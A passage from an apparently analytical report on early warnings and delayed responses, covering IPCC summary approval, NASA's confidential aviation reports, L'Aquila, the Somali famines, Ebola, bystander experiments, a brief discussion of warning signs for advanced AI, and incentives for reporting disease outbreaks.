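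Approval works by consensus, so a few delegations can hold up a sentence. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a reference to the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea spread, the reference was reportedly the last part of that year's summary to be approved. The summary's authors had heard rumours of trouble and prepared for it, and the carbon budget stayed in.

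Governments removed material from the summary of the next IPCC report, on cutting emissions. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the work, regretted the lack of agreement on how to evaluate past climate policies but denied that the text had become a "summary by policymakers", according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, a statement from his research institute, PIK. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* draws on notes from the only media organisation allowed to watch a later session, and concludes that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among those that weakened the message.

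Authors may also soften the text before governments see it. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, co-written by a former IPCC lead author, suggests that scientists may avoid clear statements after many rounds of critical comments. A finding cut from the summary stays in the chapters, where specialists can find it, but few ministers will look there.

The case for government approval is that governments find it hard to disown what they have agreed to. Katharine Mach, who studied how the summaries change, is quoted in *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers* (2016) as saying that agreeing on every sentence "builds ownership of the science" among researchers and governments. Andresen and colleagues add that poorer countries often see "autonomous" science as work that rich countries do for themselves, and so ask for some political control at the end. The worry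 is fair for the ozone panels, since the Ozone Secretariat counts only 6 of the 66 people at the scientific panel's 2026 review meeting as experts from developing countries.

However, ownership has not produced enough action. Andresen and colleagues think climate policy would probably have been even weaker without the IPCC, but emissions have kept rising since governments adopted the climate convention in 1992. The message is not always understood, either. The study that counted the 66,000 papers found that British members of Parliament, like the public, underestimate how soon global emissions have to peak.

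Governments also control when the reports appear. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* dates the assessments to 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013 to 2014, and 2023, so the latest gap was the longest. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) describes the dispute over the timing of the seventh assessment. Many countries, including small island states, want its three main reports in 2028, in time for the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those asking for a later date because, they say, developing countries need more time to review the drafts.

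By October 2026 governments had narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). All four would publish the physical-science report in April or May 2028 and the other two reports after June, when the technical phase of the stocktake ends. The last report would appear between September 2028 and July 2029. The meeting was the sixth in a row that failed to choose a timetable. On 4 December governments agreed the 2027 budget but put off the timetable again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Through such delays, a government that could not remove an inconvenient finding might still get it published too late to matter.

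### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted crews to report such near misses. But the FAA also punishes pilots, and *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes its recognition that this "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the system, and ASRS began in 1976. The FAA pays for it and protects people who report from fines and licence suspensions.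 This protection covers unintentional violations but not crimes or accidents.

An analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the sender. If the report suggests a hazard, ASRS can send an alert to an organisation able to fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer. The anonymised reports also go into a public database. Nobody has to wait for a publication date, and no airline or agency negotiates the wording.

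ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to its NASA newsletter, *CALLBACK*. It has received over 2.3 million in total and sent more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. These figures measure activity and trust, not the number of accidents ASRS has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training have also improved, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of ASRS.

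ASRS is also a limited assessor. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, it does not verify reports, and it passes hazards on to authorities who can investigate them. It cannot order anyone to act. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one airport may mean more danger there or only more conscientious pilots. The design does shorten the disclosure lag, by making it safe to report.

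### L'Aquila and the wrong reassurance

In the winter of 2008 to 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local technician alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method seismologists did not accept. On 31 March 2009, a day after a tremor of magnitude 4.1, the national civil protection department convened its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, in the city. In a phone call recorded by police, the head of the department described the meeting as a media operation meant to calm people.

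The experts met for about an hour. They considered a large earthquake unlikely but said nobody could rule one out. Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, a claim that seismologists reject. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people might relax with a glass of wine.

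An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people. Many local families habitually left the house after a strong tremor, but relatives later testified that some victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific experts of manslaughter. An appeals court cleared the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

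Critics of trusted assessors can point out that residents had their own cautious custom, and some gave it up because experts appeared to have given a verdict. A wrong verdict does more damage when people trust it, because they stop checking for themselves. Bank supervisors made a similar mistake when they passed Ireland's largest banks in 2010.

The Commission was hardly the kind of assessor that supporters have in mind, though. It had the expertise, but the department that convened it also spoke for it, even before it had met. It issued no written finding of its own before the earthquake. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would also have described the risk poorly, because the tremors had probably raised the chance of a large earthquake many times over, but later estimates still put it well below 1% for the next few days. An international commission that the Italian government set up afterwards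 recommended giving the public regular, open estimates of the probability, which each family could have used to decide where to sleep.

### Publishing the data with the verdict

Supporters of open evidence say the assessor could address most of these failures by publishing its data too. Outsiders could then update the findings between reports, see what the negotiators left out, and challenge a false reassurance. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly said that the Himalayas could lose their glaciers within about 25 years. Outside scientists could challenge the claim because it was in print with its source, though the correction took more than two years. The IPCC revised its procedures after the embarrassment.

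This answer also shows a weakness in the case for trusted assessors. The two best-known examples, the IPCC and the ozone scientists, work almost entirely from published papers. Their success in summarising those papers and getting governments to accept the summary is poor evidence of how an assessor would handle files that nobody else can see. ASRS handles closed evidence but doesn't judge it. Bank supervisors and the outside evaluators whom some AI companies allow to test their models would be better comparisons, though the supervisors' record is mixed and the evaluators' is short.

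Sometimes publishing the data is impossible or unwise. Publishing the original ASRS reports would identify the pilots, who would then stop sending them. A list of weak banks could start runs on them, and a full account of how a virus becomes more contagious could help someone make such a virus. None of these reasons applied in L'Aquila, where residents could feel the tremors themselves and officials mainly feared public alarm.

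When the data must stay closed, an assessor can still announce its methods and its threshold for raising the alarm in advance, so that it can't quietly change the threshold later. A second assessor can examine the same files independently. The evidence can also come out after a delay, as the Federal Reserve's lending records do, and an assessor that knows others will eventually check its work has a good reason to be careful.

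## The view that information is rarely what is missing, with famine and Ebola

People who think information is rarely what is missing consider false reassurance, such as officials gave residents in L'Aquila, less common than the opposite failure, in which a warning is public, specific and right, and those who could act on it do nothing. Governments that act early spend money or lose votes straight away, and the benefit is hard to see because it is a disaster that never happens. If several governments could help, each has some reason to leave it to the others. A forecast also comes with no deadline for deciding. If this is right, opening up more evidence will shorten detection and disclosure lags that were often short already, and do little about the decision lag.

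Somalia is a useful place to check this, because two severe droughts struck it six years apart under the same open warning system.

### Eleven months of warnings before the 2011 famine

Two bodies published most of the warnings. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, forecasts hunger from rainfall, crop reports, market prices and satellite images. The Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), part of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, surveys Somalia in more detail. Nur, Busili and colleagues, in *2011 famine in South Somalia*, list the two bodies' warnings in order. The list includes:

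- August 2010: FSNAU warned that poor rains could undo that year's good harvest, and FEWS NET issued an alert about La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern that tends to bring drought to East Africa.
- 2 November 2010: FEWS NET advised that supporting people's livelihoods in advance could soften the effects.
- 26 January 2011: FSNAU reported crop failure and a severe water shortage after the rains failed.
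- 15 and 21 March 2011: FEWS NET and its partners warned that the crisis would probably worsen.
- 20 June 2011: FSNAU reported record food prices after a second poor season.
- 20 July 2011: The UN declared famine in two areas of southern Somalia.

The 15 March alert predicted "localised famine conditions" in southern Somalia in the worst case, as quoted in ENN's *Dangerous delay in responding to Horn of Africa early warnings of drought*. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, counted 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors between August 2010 and the famine declaration.

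By 20 July donors had given $309 million to that year's UN appeal for Somalia. They gave more in the next month than in the previous seven, bringing the total to $625 million. But the extra deaths had already risen sharply in April and May. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) gives a toll of 258,000, and about half of the dead were children under five.

Donors also had a milder public signal, the UN's funding appeal. The UN set it at $530 million in late 2010, using surveys from before the rains failed, and did not raise it to more than $1 billion until the famine had begun. Agencies had not asked for more because they thought donors would refuse.

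### Why donors waited

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donor governments, aid agencies and warning bodies. An official who funds early action that turns out to be unnecessary has wasted public money, and everyone can see who approved it. If the official waits and people die, many governments share the blame. One aid worker said of donor officials, "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line." Officials also get little reward for success, because it is hard to show that a crisis was averted rather than exaggerated.

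This caution is expensive. If early action costs *C* and a full emergency response costs *E*, early action is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a crisis is greater than *C*/*E*, assuming it makes the emergency response unnecessary. Bailey uses estimates for two drought-prone areas from a British government study. In Wajir, Kenya, early action costs $85 million and an emergency response $257 million, so acting early pays if the chance of a crisis is above 33%. In southern Ethiopia, where the figures are $209 million and $1,614 million, it pays above 13%. An official who waits for near-certainty uses a much higher threshold than either.

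In Somalia, donors also had political reasons to hold back. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled most of the famine area, and under American law aid workers could face up to 15 years in prison if aid reached the group. Funding for southern and central Somalia halved between 2008 and 2011. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, had left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food, and al Shabaab then banned it. Seal and Bailey argue that a timely response needs presence, access, money, operational capacity and legal protection, and that there were problems with all five. More money in March would not have solved all of these, but the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and Islamic charities could still work there and could have spent some of it.

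Information still mattered somewhat. Donors told Bailey that they responded to forecasts of deaths and malnutrition, while the warnings mostly described rainfall, prices and numbers of people at risk. One donor called a February 2011 warning "not useful to unlock resources". A more persuasive forecast might have helped a little, though it would not have changed the anti-terrorism laws.

### The drought of 2016 and 2017

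In the next severe drought, FEWS NET issued alerts on 11 November 2016 and 16 January 2017, according to World Vision (2017). In the January alert, FEWS NET (2017) warned that famine would be expected if the coming rains were very poor, purchasing power fell to the level of 2010 and 2011, and aid did not get through. This warning was about as conditional as the one in March 2011, yet donors moved quickly. Britain approved £10 million in January and another £100 million in February, and pressed other governments to follow.

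| | 2010–2011 drought | 2016–2017 drought |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that named famine as the worst case | March 2011 | January 2017 |
| Share of the year's appeal money in by the end of March | Not reported | 44% of $959 million |
| Share in by the end of June | 21% of $880 million | 62% |
| UN declaration of famine | July 2011 | None |
| Estimated extra deaths | About 256,000 to 258,000 | 44,700 (2017–2018) or 79,600 (2017–2019) |

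The shares of appeal money come from *Rapid Real-Time Review* (DuBois, Harvey and Taylor, 2018), an assessment of the British response. It attributes the speed partly to a shared determination not to repeat 2011, and partly to arrangements already in place before the drought. Britain had a four-year humanitarian programme in Somalia, a reserve it could release quickly, staff with authority to decide locally, and partners already at work. In this report's terms, these arrangements gave Britain a backstop. VOA's *Flexibility, Planning Cut Somali Famine Threat, Report Says* describes a charity's similar conclusion that people fared better where donors could shift money to emergency projects.

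DuBois and colleagues say nobody can prove that aid prevented a famine, because Somalis also helped one another and families abroad sent home far more money than donors gave. They also think agencies could have started in mid-2016. Many people died, although no famine was declared. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023) estimated 44,700 extra deaths in 2017 and 2018, and as many as 163,800 on pessimistic assumptions. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used many more surveys and a longer period, and estimated 79,600. It put the toll of the next drought, from 2022 to mid-2024, at 71,100, more than 90% of them young children.

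Despite the lesson of 2011, governments and agencies again failed to act in advance of the next drought, according to Community Jameel's *Dangerous Delay 2*, which lists public warnings from August 2020 onwards.

### Whether a formal declaration brings money

Many aid workers concluded from the 2011 famine that only the word "famine" gets donors to pay. A UN declaration comes too late for prevention, because it requires evidence that at least 20% of households have almost no food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day.

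The Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* (2023) compared funding in the four months before and after 16 declarations and warnings in six countries. Funding for Somalia rose from $94 million to $1,028 million after the 2011 declaration, but no later declaration or warning was followed by a similar rise. Funding fell after nine of the 16. The 2011 rise is also hard to attribute to the declaration, because American officials found a way around their anti-terrorism rules at about the same time.

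The time of year may matter more than the type of announcement. All four announcements made between January and March were followed by a rise, but only three of the other 12 were. Donors often commit a new year's budget in those months, so part of the increase after January 2017 would probably have come anyway. Comparing 2011 with 2017 by calendar year avoids this problem and still shows a large difference.

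### Ebola in 2014

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa probably began in Guinea in December 2013, but doctors did not identify the virus until March 2014. Information really was missing for those three months, but it was public after that. On 31 March MSF, which was treating patients, called the epidemic unprecedented, and a spokesman for the World Health Organization (WHO) replied that it was still relatively small. New cases then slowed for a while, which made the WHO's view look reasonable, although the virus was spreading undetected in places where families hid the sick.

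In late June MSF announced that the epidemic was out of control and that its teams could not take on more. The WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, about six and a half weeks later. In that time reported cases rose from roughly 530 to 1,800, doubling about every 26 days. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails showing that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. An independent panel that the WHO appointed called the delay unjustifiable.

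The declaration did not produce an adequate response by itself. In mid-September, after the disease had reached Nigeria by air and infected American aid workers, the United States announced that it would send about 3,000 troops. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. The WHO had no emergency fund of its own in 2014, and its member states set one up the following year.

### The smoke-filled room

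Social psychologists have studied why people in groups ignore a danger that each of them can see. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then blew smoke in through a wall vent. They ended the experiment after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
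|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of 24 students |
| One student and two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore the smoke | 10% of 10 students |
| Three students who knew nothing about the experiment | 38% of 8 groups |

If three students had each behaved as they would alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Latané and Darley argued that each student hid any alarm while checking how the others reacted, so they all saw calm faces. Students who stayed in the room tended to explain the smoke as steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

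In a companion experiment by Darley and Latané, students could not see one another's reactions. Each sat in a separate room and heard someone over an intercom apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Calm faces could not have reassured these students, so the likelier explanation is that those who thought others were listening felt less responsible.

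Donors have both problems, since each can take the others' inaction as a sign that the danger is overstated, and no single government can prevent a famine or be blamed for one. But unlike the students, governments can talk to each other and make binding promises. People are also not always so passive. Philpot and colleagues (2019) watched security-camera footage of 219 street disputes in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. Britain's early funding in 2017 may have prompted other donors to act, as one student getting up would have prompted the rest of the group.

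### A fire alarm for advanced AI

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied the smoke experiment to AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He argued that a fire alarm is mainly meant to create common knowledge that there may be a fire, so that people can leave without looking foolish. Smoke under a door is often better evidence of fire, but it doesn't create that common knowledge.

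He claimed that no event before such AI arrives will play this role, because even the people building a technology can think it is far away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi doubted in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, three years before he ran one. He concluded that researchers will keep saying general AI is decades off, and that people who wait for clear signs before acting will in effect not act at all.

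Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that embarrassment explains the smoke experiment as fully as he supposed, since other people's calm is also evidence that nothing is wrong. She also thought a fire alarm was a poor model for an argument that goes on for years. She argued that people change their minds through discussion, surveys and statements by respected experts, each of which makes concern a little easier to express. She added that groups have dealt with many dangers that had no alarm.

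The Somali record supports Grace's view that an alarm is not necessary for action. A famine declaration is about as close to a fire alarm as officials have come, and in 2017 donors acted without one. Later declarations and warnings elsewhere often brought no extra money, which suggests that an alarm may not be enough either. But donors in 2017 remembered the famine in Somalia six years earlier. If the first AI takeoff were a disaster, nobody would have an earlier one to learn from, so Yudkowsky's pessimism seems better founded in that case.

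### Amartya Sen and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known case on the other side when he observed that no substantial famine had ever struck an independent democracy with a fairly free press. India had famines under British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed some three million people, but has had none on that scale since independence. In China, where the press could not report what was happening, perhaps 30 million people died of famine between 1958 and 1961. Censorship also helped mislead the government, because local officials had exaggerated the harvests.

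Sen thought that newspapers tell the government where people are going hungry. He also thought they make it politically damaging to do nothing, because voters read the news too. Only this second effect answers the complaint that warnings are ignored.

Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested the argument in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), using data from 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992. Governments did more after crop failures and floods in states where more people read newspapers. Newspaper circulation that was 1% higher went with 2.4% more public food distribution and 5.5% more spending on disaster relief. Newspaper readers tend to be better educated and better organised, which may account for some of this relationship.

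Critics have found cases that are hard to reconcile with Sen's claim. Demographers estimate that over 100,000 extra people died during a drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s. Malawi and Niger were both democracies when they had food crises in 2002 and 2005, and Bailey notes that donors ignored predictions of Niger's crisis until it was too late. Sen's supporters can reply that these were not substantial famines or not full democracies, but that makes the claim harder to test. India's colonial government also wrote Famine Codes in the 1880s that told local officials what signs to look for and when to open relief works, so rules forced decisions well before India was a democracy. Sen accepted that a free press does much less about ordinary, year-round hunger, which is seldom news.

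The people starving in Somalia were not the ones reading the warnings, and they could not vote out the American or British officials who decided on the money. Publicity therefore had to work through foreign television, which is unreliable. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), estimated that a food shortage must kill almost 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on American network news. When coverage does come, it can bring a very fast response. One of Bailey's interviewees recalled a minister's office asking for "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon".

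Sen's argument and the Somali evidence are therefore compatible. Open evidence seems to speed up a response when the people in danger, or others who care about them, can punish those who ignore the evidence.

### When FEWS NET went offline

In early 2025 the US government froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET stopped work for six months. According to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), FEWS NET stopped reporting on Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan in the summer of 2026. The State Department said on 31 August that reports on all three would resume in September. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former American aid official, thinks the government did not want its own forecasters to document the damage from its aid cuts. The State Department said that coverage has always changed with need, priorities and cost.

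Nobody appears to have measured how the 2025 shutdown of FEWS NET affected the speed or size of any response. This would be hard to do because the same order also stopped the aid that FEWS NET's forecasts helped to direct. The 2026 pause looks more like an experiment because it covered only three countries, but the US government had already cut aid heavily to those three.

The Feinstein International Center's study contains a hint that the loss could matter. It traces the large American contribution to Somalia in 2022 to internal messages that FEWS NET had been sending since late 2021. These private messages to the largest donor may have achieved more than FEWS NET's published maps did, and USAID, the agency that received them, has since closed.

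Other public warnings continued without FEWS NET. allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the UN appealed for aid to Somalia and said one district was at credible risk of famine. In September the WFP said it could help fewer than 5% of Somalis facing emergency levels of hunger from October, according to Xinhua's *WFP warns of critical funding shortfalls as climate risks surge in Somalia* (2026). The WFP had reached more than four million people a month during the drought of 2022 and 2023.

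## Whether publicity brings warnings out sooner or drives them into hiding

Satellites can measure rainfall in Somalia even if a local government dislikes the results. But the first evidence of a new disease is usually in hospital records and laboratory samples, and the government that controls them stands to lose money if the news gets out. Supporters of openness expect outside scrutiny to shorten the disclosure lag, while supporters of confidentiality expect officials who fear publicity to wait longer to tell anyone, or to avoid looking for evidence. Outbreaks are the best test of these predictions because many countries have them and investigators usually work out afterwards when each one began.

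### What a government loses by reporting

In 1991 Peru reported an outbreak of cholera, and its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost about $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work. A government that watched this happen had good reason to delay reporting the next outbreak. If the outbreak fizzles out, the government has lost nothing by keeping quiet, and if it grows, the bans arrive a few weeks later.

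All countries would be safer if everyone reported outbreaks promptly and nobody punished them for it. But Worsnop (2017) points out in *Provoking Barriers* that governments cannot credibly promise in advance to leave their borders open, because ministers gain by closing them when voters are frightened. In a 2015 survey of the national offices that notify the WHO, cited in PreventionWeb's *Preparedness efforts for health threats*, 40% worried that a report could damage their country's image and 33% that it could hurt tourism or trade.

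Official bans cause only part of the loss. During the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe form of pneumonia, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Many travellers chose to stay away, which rules about bans cannot prevent.

### SARS and the rules that followed it

In 2002 the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the spread of disease between countries, covered only a short list of familiar diseases, and the WHO could not publish news of an outbreak unless the country concerned confirmed it. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) reports that on 27 November 2002 a system that scanned news media for the WHO picked up signs of a flu outbreak in southern China. The WHO asked the Chinese government for details, but the government dismissed the request, so the WHO could not publish the warning.

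Hong Kong newspapers then began reporting an unusual pneumonia. On 10 February 2003 the WHO asked again, and ProMED published a report of the disease the same day. ProMED is an email service that posts outbreak news from doctors, the press and the public without waiting for official clearance. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014), China reported 300 cases and five deaths on 11 February and later dated the outbreak to 16 November, 87 days before that report. Later in February an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to international travellers. The WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March. SARS reached 29 countries and killed about 900 people.

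Private enquiries had produced nothing for more than ten weeks, and China confirmed the outbreak within a day of the story appearing abroad. But the Hong Kong newspapers could report on Guangdong only because it was next door and many people crossed the border, so a remote outbreak might have stayed hidden longer.

Governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in 2007. A country must now assess a possible international emergency within 48 hours, and notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that there may be one. The WHO may collect reports from unofficial sources and ask the government to verify them. If the government won't cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries if the risk is large enough. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006) argued that using unofficial sources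 reduces a government's incentive to hide an outbreak, since hiding it is less likely to work.

Unofficial reports soon became the WHO's usual way of learning about possible outbreaks. According to *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, a review of how countries watch for diseases that spread from animals, they prompted most of the investigations the WHO had recently opened. But a false rumour can bring unwarranted bans on a country that lacks the laboratories to disprove it.

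Governments promised less about travel and trade bans. The WHO can recommend against closing borders, but its advice is not binding. A country that goes further than the advice must have a scientific reason and review the measure within three months. If the measure seriously disrupts travel or trade, the country must also send its justification to the WHO within 48 hours. A country that ignores these requirements faces no penalty.

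Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 do not close that gap. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reported that they create a new highest alert level, a "pandemic emergency", which the WHO can declare when, for example, a virus threatens to spread across borders and overwhelm health systems. Each country must also name a national authority to carry out the Regulations. A new committee will help countries comply but cannot punish them. The United States rejected the amendments.

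### Whether the power to publish made countries more candid

Ge tested whether the WHO's new power to publish changed what governments do, starting with a model of how a country decides whether to report an outbreak. A country with a severe outbreak loses 1 if it gets no help. If it reports, powerful states send aid, which reduces the loss, and impose bans, which increase it. They treat close political and economic partners better, because bans on those countries hurt them too. If α measures the closeness of those ties from 0 to 1, the country receives aid of (1 + α)/γ and faces bans of (1 − α)/λ, where γ and λ are how costly aid and bans are to the powerful states. Ge assumes that aid costs more, and the table uses γ = 4 and λ = 2.

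| Ties to powerful states (α) | Aid | Bans | Loss if it reports | Loss if it hides the outbreak and nobody finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In Ge's model, a well-connected country reports an outbreak even if no one can force it to, while an isolated country hides the outbreak if it can. If the WHO can and will publish, the isolated country faces the aid and the bans whether or not it reports, and hiding the outbreak also embarrasses it, so it may as well report. It ends up worse off than when it could keep the secret. Ge also assumes that bans help contain disease, although the WHO usually advises against them, and cites research suggesting that they can help early in an outbreak.

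To check the prediction, Ge counted 2,874 notices from the WHO's public bulletin, Disease Outbreak News, by year for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge used UN General Assembly votes to measure each country's political distance from the United States. After governments agreed on the new rules in 2005, reporting rose more in countries further from the United States. One extra point of distance was associated with about 8% more notices in the simplest comparison and 38% more in the most detailed one. These percentages are based on each year's notices plus one, because most countries had none in most years. There was no such link with distance from China or Russia.

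The estimates agree in direction but range from 8% to 38%, depending heavily on the statistical method. The bulletin also changed at the same time. Before the reform, the WHO could post a notice only if the country confirmed it, so some of the extra notices might reflect the WHO's new freedom to post rather than any government's greater willingness to report. Ge dropped the notices that gave no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. However, a count of notices is weak evidence of speed, because countries may have reported more outbreaks without reporting any of them sooner.

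### Whether an alarm provokes the bans

The same reform let the WHO declare an international emergency, and the declarations may have made reporting more damaging for the affected country. Worsnop recorded when each of 194 countries restricted travel or trade during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. Guinea had reported cases in March, and the WHO declared an emergency on 8 August while advising against general bans. Forty-four countries imposed restrictions that the WHO had not recommended. Only Gambia and Bahrain did so before the declaration. The others acted from 9 August onward, and almost half of the 44 acted within two weeks of the declaration.

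Allowing for the number of cases, Worsnop found that about 1.3 more countries a day imposed restrictions during those two weeks than during the rest of the epidemic. The difference remained after an adjustment for media coverage. The number of cases did not predict bans. A smaller wave of restrictions followed in October, after a nurse caught Ebola in Texas, so frightening news can have the same effect without a declaration.

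The declaration seems to have determined when many governments acted. It is harder to know how many would eventually have acted without it, since the epidemic kept growing and fear of it probably would have grown too. Still, WHO officials had reason to worry in June 2014 that a declaration would harm the affected countries.

Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, found that every party to the Regulations had restricted its borders against the WHO's advice by the end of March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with about a quarter in 2014 and in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. New restrictions clustered after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January and after it called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. Japan, the United States and other governments gave one of these announcements as their reason. The 2020 evidence is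 weaker than that from 2014, because by March the virus was spreading so widely that most countries would surely have closed their borders anyway.

Worsnop and colleagues argue that the WHO has been treating a conflict of interest as a lack of information. A government that only wants to know what works will follow good advice, but one that fears looking passive will treat a declaration as a reason to act unless ignoring the advice has consequences for it. By that reasoning, the new "pandemic emergency" level may provoke more bans than the old one, because it is a stronger warning with no new penalty attached.

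Bans follow reports, but this does not prove that countries delay reports to avoid bans. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) examined this question using data on how quickly countries reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, and found evidence that unwillingness to report, as well as a lack of staff and laboratories, led to delays. The two causes are hard to separate because a government that does not want to know about outbreaks has little reason to pay for the laboratories that would find them.

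### Omicron, reported in days and punished in hours

In November 2021, South African scientists noticed an odd pattern in some coronavirus test results, sequenced the samples and found a heavily mutated variant. South Africa told the WHO on 24 November, 15 days after the date of the earliest known sample, and announced the finding publicly the next day. That evening, Britain said it would suspend flights from six countries in southern Africa. On 26 November the WHO named the variant Omicron, European Union countries agreed to stop flights, and the United States announced a ban on most travellers from eight countries. Think Global Health cites the episode as a reason for other countries to hesitate before reporting.

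On 30 November 2021 Dutch officials disclosed that they had found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa announced the variant. The travel bans had targeted the countries that looked hardest for Omicron, when it was already in Europe. Britain and the United States lifted their bans within about five weeks.

South Africa kept reporting new variants after the Omicron travel bans. In April 2022 its scientists announced two more, BA.4 and BA.5, and no comparable bans followed. South Africa could have gained very little by hiding Omicron, because its scientists belonged to an international network that routinely shares sequences, and other laboratories would have found the variant within days anyway. The bans may have done more to discourage governments with weaker scientific institutions, which could plausibly have said nothing, but there is no good way to count the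 reports they didn't make.

### When a report brings help

In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) studied bacterial meningitis in 54 African countries and found that two policy changes pushed reporting in opposite directions. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford. Saudi officials reportedly focused on pilgrims from countries known to have meningitis, so a country that reported cases could make the journey harder for its citizens. In 1996, after a large epidemic in Africa, the WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed a threshold.

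After the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis in a year fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Under the vaccine scheme, it rose by about 6 points a year relative to the same trend. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles, which neither policy affected, as a comparison, the fall shrank to 3.4 points and became only marginally significant, while the rise held up at 6.6 points. The evidence that the vaccine scheme encouraged reporting is therefore statistically stronger than the evidence that the Saudi rule discouraged it.

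The pattern across countries also suggests that some were hiding cases. Most African meningitis occurs in a belt of 21 countries south of the Sahara that are widely known to be at risk. These countries mostly kept reporting after the Saudi vaccine rule. Countries outside the belt, which had fewer cases and could more plausibly claim to have none, largely stopped reporting. If the rule had prevented outbreaks, reports from the belt should have fallen too.

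The WHO improved its reporting method when it launched the vaccine scheme, which probably explains some of the later rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues think it cannot explain all of it, because better methods should have helped most inside the belt, but the rise was larger outside it. They measured whether a country reported anything in a given year, so their study, like Ge's, doesn't show how many days sooner warnings came. The scheme did give countries a reason to report quickly, since they could get the vaccine only after reporting.

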